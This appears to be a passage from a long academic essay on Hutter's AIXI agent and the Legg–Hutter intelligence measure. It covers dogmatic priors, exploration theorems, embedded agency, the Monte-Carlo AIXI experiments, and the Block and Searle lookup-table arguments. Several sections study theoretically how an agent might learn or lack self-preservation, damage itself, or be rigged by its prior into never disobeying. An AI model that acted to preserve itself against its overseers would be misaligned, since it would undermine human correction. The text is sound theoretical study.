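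Leike also constructed a prior that disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its future reward, then follows whichever proven program gives the highest estimate. Leike's machine runs a search for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside every program. If the search succeeded, the machine would output an estimate of 2, more than any agent can earn. Arithmetic is presumably consistent, so this never happens, and the machine behaves like an ordinary one. But a proof that a program never overestimates its reward would also prove that the search never succeeds, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore never finds the proof it needs for any program, however much time it has.

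### Rigging the intelligence score

Υ uses the same weights as AIXI, so anyone who can manipulate AIXI's prior can also manipulate the score. As described earlier, one can choose weights that give a particular AIXI a score of at most 0.001. The dogmatic prior leads to two further results.

With the right starting weights on environments, any computable policy can score almost as high as the best agent. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of "Lazy", a policy that does nothing forever. Suppose that Lazy scores 0.2 and AIXI scores 0.7 on an ordinary machine, and that 99% of the weight then moves to an environment that punishes any action. Lazy still scores 0.2, because nothing changes for an agent that does nothing. If the ordinary AIXI acts in the first round, it scores 0.007, because it gets its 0.7 only in the remaining 1% of the weight.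 No agent can beat Lazy by more than 0.01. Lazy now ranks among the most intelligent agents because the new weights lower its rivals' scores.

An AIXI can also score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine's Υ. The agent that minimizes expected reward has the lowest score. It isn't computable, but a finite table of its early actions can come arbitrarily close to its score. That table can serve as the policy π of a dogmatic prior. The expected reward for following π is low but never zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, so AIXI will follow π if ε is small enough.

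In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Ten years later, he and Leike concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of reference machine, and that it can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem. The proofs fully support this, because a guarantee for every universal machine would have to cover the dogmatic ones. More recent statements specify the prior. For example, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, write that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward "under this prior".

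### Why the same trick barely harms a predictor

Suppose a predictor gives 99% of its weight to some wrong hypothesis and 1% to an ordinary universal mixture. By dominance, its total loss over an infinite sequence can exceed the ordinary mixture's by at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. The wrong hypothesis keeps its weight only if it predicts the data about as well as the ordinary mixture, and then believing it does little harm. If it predicts badly, the data reduce its weight, because the predictor's beliefs don't affect which data it receives.

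The environment ν can keep its weight and still do harm because, as long as the agent obeys, ν predicts every observation as well as ξ does. It is wrong only about what would happen if the agent disobeyed. A bias of 100 to 1 therefore adds less than seven bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can make an agent lose most of its reward in every round.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists working on prediction treat the choice of machine as largely unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. This works for convergence and error bounds, but for AIXI it would leave out most of what one would like to prove.

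However, accurate prediction is only guaranteed in the long run. On the indifference machine, every program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has rounds, so the bound on the number of errors is high enough to allow one in every round.

Averaging over all machines still requires a choice, because someone has to choose the machines' weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies such an average for a different purpose, to model how a predictor learns from a collection of separate texts. As the predictor sees more texts, it shifts weight towards the machines that predicted them well. Young proves that every average of this kind is identical to the prior of some single machine, and that the prior of every universal machine is such an average.

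### Whether contrived machines matter

One objection is that nobody would choose either of these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that both are unnatural, and their theorems prove only that bad machines exist, not that they are common. An ordinary programming language was not designed to make one policy safe and every other policy disastrous. But the objection needs a rule that excludes the bad machines, and the rule Leike and Hutter consider, based on the length of translation programs, doesn't do this well.

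The rule would accept a machine only if it and some trusted machine can each imitate the other with a short translator. Leike and Hutter tabulate upper limits on the translators' lengths for their own constructions. Running ordinary programs on the indifference machine takes one extra bit for each round of the agent's lifetime. A lifetime of a million rounds would take a million bits, so the rule would exclude this machine. Running them on the dogmatic machine takes only $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 30 bits for ε of one in a billion.

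In the other direction, the trusted machine has to describe itself, the policy π and the number ε. "Do nothing" and 0.01 have very short descriptions, so the dogma adds little to the total length. A rule strict enough to exclude the machine that rewards doing nothing would probably exclude many ordinary programming languages too. The rule would work better against a dogma that takes millions of bits to describe.

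Leike and Hutter themselves object that the rule only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine. If the trusted machine were dogmatic, machines with the same dogma would pass easily. Müller tried to find natural machines without starting from a trusted one, but failed.

The reply is reasonable practical advice, but anyone who makes it has to drop the claim that universality is enough and add to AIXI's definition that the machine must be natural, and nobody has defined "natural". Even a natural machine wouldn't restore the stronger guarantees, because Orseau's theorem about agents that stop exploring holds for every universal prior. Leike summarizes the two results in his slides as "Bad priors are bad" and "Good priors are not asymptotically optimal".

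Genewein and colleagues also accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. The data would then largely determine the prior. This is sensible for building useful systems, but such an agent starts with knowledge of a particular world, which Hutter's "unbiased" agent was supposed to lack.

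### Acting on what one believes

A different defence is that AIXI does behave this way, but that this is not a fault. If an agent is 99% sure that disobedience means permanent ruin, obeying is the right decision. Similarly, it is reasonable for a chemist to refuse to taste an unknown white powder, even though the chemist then never finds out whether it was sugar.

Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on AIXI with utility functions, takes this view in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Wyeth argues that the reference machine encodes some knowledge, which is unsurprising because a concept can be simpler in one language than in another. Wyeth calls an agent's refusal to explore when it judges the risk too high "a reasonable feature not a bug". Wyeth also says people can correct the agent's misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of actions and results,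 instead of leaving it to discover everything for itself.

This works as a defence of AIXI's reasoning. Leike and Hutter don't claim that AIXI miscalculates, and any agent that maximises expected reward under the dogmatic prior would act as AIXI does.

But if the machine can encode knowledge, it can also encode error, and AIXI is then only as good as the beliefs someone gave it. It also loses the merit Hutter claimed for it, that the user doesn't have to supply the starting beliefs. On this defence, an agent's Υ score becomes its expected success according to the examiner's beliefs, so two examiners with different machines can rank the same agents in opposite orders without either making a mistake. The chemist avoids white powders because of evidence about poisons, whereas AIXI avoids disobedience because of how someone wrote the machine.

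Wyeth's remedy works against the prior described above, because one recorded act of disobedience followed by an ordinary reward eliminates ν. But one can write another prior in which only disobedience after round 1,000,000 is punished. A record of the first million rounds would not change that belief, and the people who supplied the record would have no sign that anything was wrong. To choose records that correct every serious misconception, they would need to know which misconceptions the prior contains. Wyeth allows that there may be more to say about which machines are natural. This suggests that the records alone aren't enough.

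### Making the agent explore

The remaining reply is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail and recommends adding exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling. If environments where disobedience is harmless have 1% of the weight, Thompson sampling takes about a hundred draws on average to pick one. The agent then disobeys, and if nothing terrible happens, it stops believing that disobedience is disastrous.

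Adding bursts of exploration to AIXI removes the dependence on the prior in the long run, which neither of the other replies can do. But Leike and Hutter point out that the resulting agent, BayesExp, must take actions that "it itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) states and proves this worry as a theorem. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated. Being unable to destroy itself is no handicap for a program that can only play chess, but it could mean that an agent in the physical world has lost most of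 its power to act. The theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent isn't guaranteed near-maximal reward forever, because with that guarantee it could stop exploring. Even without that assumption, the results covered every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time.

Forced exploration therefore gives up the principle that made AIXI attractive, that an agent should choose whatever it expects to bring the most reward. In the example with ε = 0.01, the exploring agent accepts what it estimates to be a 99% chance of permanent ruin. It gains a great deal and loses almost nothing if that belief came from a rigged machine, but it loses everything if the belief was true. The agent can't tell which is the case before it acts, because its observations are the same in both.

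## Does AIXI have the traits people call intelligent?

An agent can be optimal by its own prior and still guess two bits out of three wrong, so AIXI's optimality doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. Hutter has another argument, which starts from the traits people associate with intelligence, such as learning, planning and creativity:

1. These traits help an agent reach its goals.
2. AIXI reaches its goals as well as any agent can.
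3. Therefore AIXI has these traits.

The first premise draws on Hutter's 2003 claim that one can express most or all known facets of intelligence as maximising some utility function. He suggested that for animals and humans, the goal is to survive and spread. The second premise holds by construction, but only under AIXI's own weights.

Almost anything can be expressed this way, including a stone, which maximises the utility function that gives 1 for lying still and 0 for everything else. The argument needs the stronger claim that a trait brings an agent more of the reward it already pursues. This is often true of people, but many human abilities are useful only because our memory and time are limited. A good organiser writes lists, and a good mathematician finds a short proof instead of checking a billion cases. An agent with perfect memory and unlimited computation needs neither, so it could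 succeed without some of the traits that make people successful.

### Hutter's list

In his 2012 survey, Hutter argues that AIXI has all or most of the properties that an intelligent rational agent should have. He says some are built in and most have to emerge, and he admits that most of his claims have not yet been proved. The table sorts twelve traits according to his comments on each.

| Trait | Hutter's case for AIXI | Status |
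|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Solomonoff induction finds general rules in past data | Built in |
| Planning | AIXI searches every possible future up to the end of its life | Built in |
| Knowledge | It remembers everything, and its short programs are models of the world | Built in, but nobody has studied how different kinds of memory would arise |
| Learning | It learns from reward by design and can learn from a teacher | Partly built in, partly proved |
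| Prediction | It contains an optimal predictor | Proved only in part |
| Pattern recognition | Classifying things is a form of prediction | Same as prediction |
| Association | Kolmogorov complexity can measure how similar two things are | Expected to emerge |
| Reasoning | AIXI would learn logic if logic brought reward | Expected to emerge |
| Problem solving | This is reasoning directed at a goal | Expected to emerge |
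| Creativity | Creative people are often more successful | Expected to emerge |
| Self-awareness | AIXI would need a model of itself | Left open |
| Consciousness | Hutter leaves this to philosophers | Left open |

The traits are not independent. Hutter reduces pattern recognition to prediction and problem solving to reasoning. Nearly all the traits supported by any proof come from two mechanisms, Solomonoff induction and the search over future actions.

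Hutter found it curious that there were only "weak and limited rigorous results" on AIXI's ability to predict. Prediction ought to be the easiest trait to prove, since AIXI contains a predictor with excellent guarantees. The dogmatic prior that Leike and Hutter described three years later rules out any strong result that holds for every reference machine. AIXI can also have an ability that helps to reach a goal and never use it. The AIXI that gets only a third of the bits right learns what the bits are. Before each wrong guess it correctly expects a reward of 0, which amounts to knowing that the other bit is correct, but its dogmatic prior keeps it from acting on that knowledge.

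Deduction plays no part in AIXI's design. Hutter regards logic as a limiting case that applies when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, and he thinks it would be interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically. But AIXI may not need to. Suppose it earns a reward for saying correctly whether a number is prime. After enough examples, it gives most of the weight to programs that check each answer by calculation. When the next number is $2^{61}-1$, AIXI's equation includes the results of those programs, however long they run, so AIXI answers correctly just by comparing the rewards for "yes" and "no", whereas a mathematician would have to reason.

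### Planning in the equation

Planning is the trait with the strongest case for being built into AIXI, because specific symbols in AIXI's definition represent it. A game from *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) illustrates planning well. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10 points, and meeting the tiger gives a penalty of 100. Listening gives a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time.

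Opening a door at once gives an average reward of −45. After the agent has listened once, opening the better door gives an average of −6.5, and after two sounds from the same side it gives about 6.7. For an agent that has learned these probabilities, the innermost $\max$ in AIXI's equation picks the better door for each series of sounds. The preceding $\sum$ averages over what the agent might hear, and the outermost $\max$ compares listening with opening a door now.

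An agent that considered only the next reward would also do well here, since losing 1 by listening is better than losing 45 or 6.5. In a harder version, the agent starts on a chair and has to stand up before it can open a door, but listening helps only while it is sitting. Standing up is useful only for what it allows afterwards, so the agent has to plan the whole series: listen, listen again, stand up, open. AIXI's search covers such plans automatically.

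### Creativity as a promise

Hutter defines creativity as the ability to have innovative ideas and carry them out. He observes that creative people are often more successful than unimaginative ones, and concludes that AIXI, "the ultimate success-driven agent", should be highly creative. He adds that nobody has yet formalised or proved this, or even given an example.

The observation about people gives the conclusion little support. Tall people are often better at basketball, but a machine that never missed a shot wouldn't have to be tall. AIXI compares every possible plan, so it can find an unusual one without having anything like an idea. If only results matter, AIXI would count as creative whenever an unusual plan had the highest expected reward.

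Even on that generous reading, there is reason to doubt that AIXI is creative. Innovation usually means trying something with an unknown outcome, and a universal prior doesn't make AIXI explore enough. The claim that successful agents are creative therefore doesn't show that AIXI is. To show that, someone would have to define creativity without referring to success and then prove that AIXI meets the definition, at least for some stated class of reference machines.

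### An agent outside its own world

Hutter calls an agent self-aware if it has and uses a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm, as well as a model of the world. In 2012 he asked whether AIXI is self-aware in this sense and left the question open.

Later work suggests that AIXI does not have all the traits people call intelligent. Each program in AIXI's equation receives the agent's actions as input, so it has to predict the observations and rewards but not the actions. No program could fully predict the actions, because it would have to compute what AIXI does, and AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, now list AIXI's inability to regard itself as part of its environment as a shortcoming.

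Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after René Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. AIXI responds to what it observes, but its calculations do not allow for an event in the world that changes how it chooses. They mention that AIXI is commonly compared to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. The player's character may die, but nothing in the game can harm the player.

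Suppose AIXI could run on a computer inside a robot that earns a reward of 0.5 per round. Pulling out a certain cable brings a single reward of 1 but damages the computer, which then chooses actions at random and earns only 0.1 per round. AIXI's equation has a $\max$ for every future round, so AIXI calculates future rewards as if it will still choose the best action after the damage. If it expects the rest of the world to stay the same, it pulls the cable because it expects to keep earning 0.5 per round afterward.

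AIXI can partly account for such dangers. One of its programs ignores all actions after the cable comes out and gives a reward of 0.1 per round, which is a correct forecast, though for the wrong reason. But before the damage, this program fits the data no better than one without the special rule, and it is probably longer. A teacher could help by punishing AIXI whenever it touches the cable.

Hutter considered a similar robot, rewarded for keeping its battery full, avoiding damage and pleasing its teachers. He thought that without a teacher it would run out of power at first, and he left open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. He also expected AIXI to improve itself, since this would bring more reward. That is plausible for better cameras or limbs, but AIXI's calculation already assumes it will make the best choice in every future round, so it would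 assign no value to a better method of choosing.

A related problem is that a world containing a second AIXI isn't among the first one's hypotheses, so the theorem that its predictions converge doesn't apply. Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its list of hypotheses, agent 1's beliefs change, and its own policy may change too. Agent 2 then has to add that new policy, which may change agent 2's policy and leave agent 1's list incomplete again. The two agents need a list that already includes the policies of the agents who use it.

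### Putting the agent back into the world

The most direct fix is to treat the agent's actions as data too. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent called joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. Its actions then affect its beliefs, because hypotheses that predicted those actions well gain weight.

Theorists had generally assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it in perhaps the simplest environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Every second bit of the sequence copies the one before, which is the pattern that $M$ sometimes fails to learn. So for some series of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the reward will match its choice.

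They also found that if the predictions are rescaled to add up to one, they become accurate in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever the actions. Random environments remain an open problem. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce a series that misleads it, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in practice.

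Earlier repairs changed the theory more. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, the device that Kim and Lee later used for AIQI. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but object that the agent still has unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and made the agent only a group of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

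*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with a new oracle. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent has both a self-model, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts what follows. The oracle answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. This avoids the endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict", because the mixture already covers universes whose inhabitants use it. The paper proves that such an oracle can exist mathematically, though no computer could run it.

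An agent with such a self-model can behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other copy does, so an agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects. An embedded agent that is sure it faces a copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, so it compares 3 points with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether cooperating for this reason is rational.

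The new theory doesn't remove the problem of dogmatic beliefs and could make it worse. An embedded agent may take its own departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe. The paper also proves that, on at least one reference machine, a version that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to learn the policy that is best according to its own beliefs.

These repairs show that an AIXI-style theory can include a self-model, but the agents that have one are different from AIXI. AIXI has no self-model and still gets the highest score on Υ, because no environment in Υ can alter an agent's policy. Whether a trait helps an agent reach its goals therefore depends on which environments count. A robot that can damage its own computer, for example, benefits from self-awareness.

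### Games played by an approximation

Hutter also appealed to experiments. He wrote in 2012 that practical versions of AIXI were "finally muting earlier critique that UAI [universal artificial intelligence] is only a theory". The most successful was MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues built.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaced both of AIXI's uncomputable or impractical parts. Its agent used a mixture of prediction trees instead of all programs. Each tree estimated the next bit from the most recent bits of the agent's history, and smaller trees got more weight. Context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, averaged over a huge number of these trees quickly. To choose actions, the agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently done well in computer Go. It sampled several hundred or several thousand futures from its model instead of searching them all, and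 concentrated on the actions that had looked best so far.

Veness and colleagues did not give the agent the rules of the games. It first practised with many random actions, and they then measured its average reward over 5,000 rounds with no random actions. They also tried a simpler search that considers only the first action carefully and chooses the later actions in each simulated future at random.

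| Game | Rounds of practice | Reward per round | With the simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maze with cheese | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Tiger with a chair | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Grid of 16 cells | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
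| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues report that these results are optimal or nearly optimal. In the poker game, for example, the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The opponents in the other two contests were weaker. In noughts and crosses the opponent moved at random, and in rock-paper-scissors it always played rock again after winning with it.

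The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent sensed only nearby walls, food it could see or smell, and ghosts in a straight line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

This was impressive for its time, and it answered Veness and colleagues' question of whether the theory could inspire a practical design. But it is weak evidence about AIXI itself. The prediction trees used at most the last 96 bits of history, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They also chose several settings separately for each game, including how much history the agent used and how many rounds it planned ahead.

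The agent also needed help with exploration, which AIXI is supposed to handle through its own calculations. In Pacman it first acted almost entirely at random, and after 100,000 rounds it still chose about 37% of its actions that way. The games also let a player recover from mistakes by starting again, so they lack the irreversible choices that cause AIXI the most trouble.

The results provide even less evidence about particular traits. Searching several steps ahead showed a large benefit only in the tiger game with a chair, and Veness and colleagues suspected that an accurate model mattered more than planning in most of their games. U-Tree, an older learning program unconnected to AIXI, also did well in most of the games they tried it on.

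In 2012, Hutter thought it would be "sensational" if one algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. Three years later, researchers at Google DeepMind published an algorithm that had learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It used a neural network and, unlike AIXI, neither a mixture of models nor a search over possible futures.

MC-AIXI-CTW's successes at games are at most weak evidence in AIXI's favour, because failures wouldn't have counted against AIXI. If MC-AIXI-CTW had failed at every game, Hutter could reasonably have blamed the approximation and kept his view of AIXI.

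### What a checklist can prove

A list of traits can show that a definition of intelligence is bad. If the agent that does best by some definition couldn't learn, most people would reject the definition. Confirming a definition this way is much harder, because the best agents under many different definitions could have the same traits.

The choice of traits also matters, and Hutter chose the ones on which he judged his own agent. His trait-by-trait review omits other "faces" of intelligence that he names earlier in the same survey, including vision, language and self-preservation. He discusses these later, saying that AIXI would have to learn vision and language from nothing. A psychologist might have added understanding other people, and an engineer might have added working with little time and memory.

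Adding such traits wouldn't threaten the argument as Hutter uses it. If a sense of humour, for example, helps an agent reach its goals, a defender can say that AIXI would develop one. If it doesn't help, the defender can say that it isn't part of rational intelligence. The same reply works for any trait, so no trait could count as missing from AIXI.

The reply fails once someone defines a trait independently of success. Researchers have defined prediction and self-awareness this way, and AIXI does poorly on both because how well it predicts depends on the reference machine and it has no model of itself. It does much better on planning and memory, which Hutter put into its definition.

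But even the built-in traits don't guarantee intelligent behaviour. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it do nothing forever still follows the same equation as every other AIXI. It therefore has the same perfect memory, method of generalising and search through every possible future, so it would pass Hutter's checklist on all three.

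## Can behaviour alone show intelligence?

An AIXI that does nothing forever has all the right mechanisms but behaves stupidly. Conversely, an agent can behave well with almost no mechanism. Υ scores an agent only on its policy, so two agents that always act alike get the same score, even if one works out its actions and the other reads them from a list.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used such a list against a view derived from Turing, that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. His argument runs as follows:

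1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could then keep up any one-hour conversation by finding a listed one that starts the same way and typing its next line.
4. This machine has no intelligence.
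5. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the replies come about.

To support the fourth premise, Block points out that if the machine makes a pun, someone on the team thought of it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other board. Jones is sure of one point from the two games, but he gets no credit for the brilliant moves. Block adds that the machine would be no cleverer if its list had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as crude.

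He doesn't require intelligent beings to work as we do, and would count Martians with very different minds as intelligent. He also admits that he can't say much about what the right kind of processing is. By "intelligent" he means having any thought or reason at all, whereas Υ measures degrees of intelligence. But it is still a problem for Υ if something with no intelligence can score near the top.

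Υ covers a wide range of environments, so Jones would not score highly on it, because he would be lost against a single opponent. The table still could, because it has an entry for every situation. Block extends the table from conversation to a robot that sees in pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many series of such pictures are possible in any fixed time, so a table could cover them too.

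### The same machine as a theorem

For Υ, Block's thought experiment is a theorem. Leike and Hutter proved it for a version of Υ that discounts later rewards and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Take AIXI's policy $\pi$, and build a second agent that reads AIXI's actions for the first $k$ rounds from a table and then repeats one action forever. In every environment the two agents expect the same rewards during those $k$ rounds. After that their rewards differ by at most 1 per round, so the gap between their values is at most the share of the discount weights that falls after round $k$:

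$$\left|V^{\pi}_\mu - V^{\text{table}}_\mu\right| \le \frac{\gamma^{k+1} + \gamma^{k+2} + \cdots}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots} = \gamma^k$$

Υ averages these values with weights that add up to at most 1, so the same limit applies to the scores. With a discount of 0.95, a table for 90 rounds comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score, and a table for 135 rounds comes within 0.001. If the agents have a fixed lifetime, a table that covers it gets exactly AIXI's score. A long enough table also exists under Legg and Hutter's original limit on total reward, but that limit alone doesn't determine how long the table must be.

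The table agent is computable, so computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The proof works for any policy, including a person's or a dog's. Block's team could write the replies for its own table, but nobody could fill in the table for AIXI.

Each entry in the table depends on everything the agent has seen, so for the first 90 rounds of the Two Coins Game the table agent would change its guess exactly when AIXI would. No test within those rounds could distinguish them. A longer test could, because from round 91 the table agent makes the same guess whatever the coins do. But those later rounds carry less than 1% of the weight.

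The table grows exponentially with the number of rounds $k$. If there are 10 possible percepts (combinations of observation and reward), the table needs one entry for the first round, 10 for the second and 100 for the third, so its size grows like $10^k$. For 90 rounds it has about $10^{89}$ entries, roughly a billion for every atom in the observable universe.

### Rules without understanding

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out symbols that they can't tell from a native speaker's answers. He argues:

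1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Searle follows such rules in the room, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle goes further than Block, who allows that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent. Searle argues that running a program, however sophisticated, is never enough for thinking, and this applies to every computable approximation to AIXI. He agrees that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he attributes the brain's thinking to its causal powers and not to any program it runs.

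Many AI researchers answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a part can do something that the whole can't do in its own right. For example, a laptop's own software can't open an old console's games, but a program on the laptop that imitates the console can run them. Searle adds that the Chinese-speaking part of him would know only which squiggle follows which, but that is the claim his opponents dispute.

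Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers instead what the rulebook must contain. Chinese speakers can ask for the product of any two numbers, and a finite book cannot list infinitely many products, so it must contain a method of multiplying. Choi concludes that the intelligence is in the book. This argument distinguishes Searle's room from Block's table only if questions can be of any length, since a finite list would be enough for a one-hour test. It also does not affect Searle's third premise, because a book can contain a correct method without anyone in the room knowing what the symbols mean.

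### What Legg and Hutter reply

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They accept that Block's objection applies to Υ, as it does to any test of outward behaviour, but say they don't care whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They answer Searle's objection similarly, arguing that Υ already counts any improvement understanding makes to performance in a well-defined situation, and that understanding has no practical importance if it makes no measurable difference. They say the same of consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist.

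This succeeds as a defence of a performance measure. A buyer can use a car's top speed to judge what the car can do without knowing how the engine works, and Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect. But some questions about machines aren't about performance. For example, whether a machine can suffer may depend on whether it is conscious, which a high Υ score wouldn't settle.

The theorem about tables shows that a computable table of a person's reactions can score as close to that person on Υ as one likes. A high human score therefore wouldn't prove that people have some incomputable element, perhaps consciousness. Legg and Hutter suggest that it would if there were a limit on Υ for feasible machines and people scored above it. But that advantage might only show that brains use limited resources better.

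Ignoring inner workings also causes a practical problem. Nobody can test an agent in every environment, so any estimate of Υ has to generalise from a sample. Suppose two students get full marks in an arithmetic exam, one by learning the method and the other by memorising a leaked answer sheet. A teacher who knows this will expect the first to do much better on new questions. Even someone who cares only about performance therefore has a reason to ask how an agent produces it.

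The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, instead disputes Block's premise that the table has no intelligence. McDermott imagines that scientists write a program that models a human mind, then speed it up by storing its results in advance, as programmers often do. If they did this for every possible one-hour conversation, they would get Block's table without a team of writers. They would also have to store pauses, since a person would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the optimised version too, and that Block's readers look at the trivial search procedure when they should look at the whole table.

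McDermott's argument makes the fourth premise less obvious than it seems, but storing a program's results preserves its outputs, not everything that happened inside it. A printed table of square roots gives correct answers, but the calculation happened when someone compiled the table. The argument also needs an intelligent program to start from, so it could apply to a table made from an approximation to AIXI, but not to a table of AIXI's own actions.

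### Whether the table could exist

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible. Allowing $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, he gets $10^{1500}$ conversations. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long a conversation such a machine could physically sustain. He assumed speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube about $10^{-35}$ metres wide, could store enough for 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds if the machine has to fetch its replies in time. With a more reasonable storage density and a radius of one mile, it is under 6 seconds. In a blog post, *In support of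 behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber writes that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible. Defining "intelligent" as "able to reply sensibly" fails if we can coherently imagine a machine that replies sensibly without intelligence. He is right about definitions, but Shieber's calculation concerns evidence. It shows that a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour isn't reading from a complete table.

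For Υ, the size of the table depends on the discount and the number of possible percepts. With a discount of 0.5 and 10 possible percepts, a table for seven rounds comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score. It has 1,111,111 entries, which a phone could store, so the difficulty would be finding out what AIXI does. But if each percept is a picture of 10 by 10 black or white dots, the second round alone needs about $10^{30}$ entries. The physical argument is therefore strong for agents that see detailed images and plan far ahead, but weak for agents that plan only a few rounds ahead in simple worlds.

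Anyone who relies on this argument admits that resources matter, at least to what behaviour can show, because good performance is evidence against a lookup table only if real machines are too small to store one. Block discusses a stronger proposal, based on the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replies that anyone who makes this part of the definition sets a condition on internal processing, and so concedes his main point. A defender of behavioural tests can avoid the concession by using physical limits only to interpret test results, not to define intelligence.

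It is harder for Legg and Hutter to dismiss the table on the grounds that nobody could build it. They reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence, and the same objection would rule out AIXI, which they present as the most intelligent possible agent. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is even less feasible than the table.

### Whether the formula changes the subject

Another objection is that Υ gives "intelligence" a new meaning and leaves the ordinary notion undefined. Critics said the same of Block when he added a condition about inner processing. He replied that people already stop giving Jones credit once they learn how he chose his moves. If he is right, Υ rather than Block's condition departs from ordinary usage, though on Carnap's view of explication a useful replacement may do so.

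Choi faces the charge over a formula of his own, which he calls intelligence density:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

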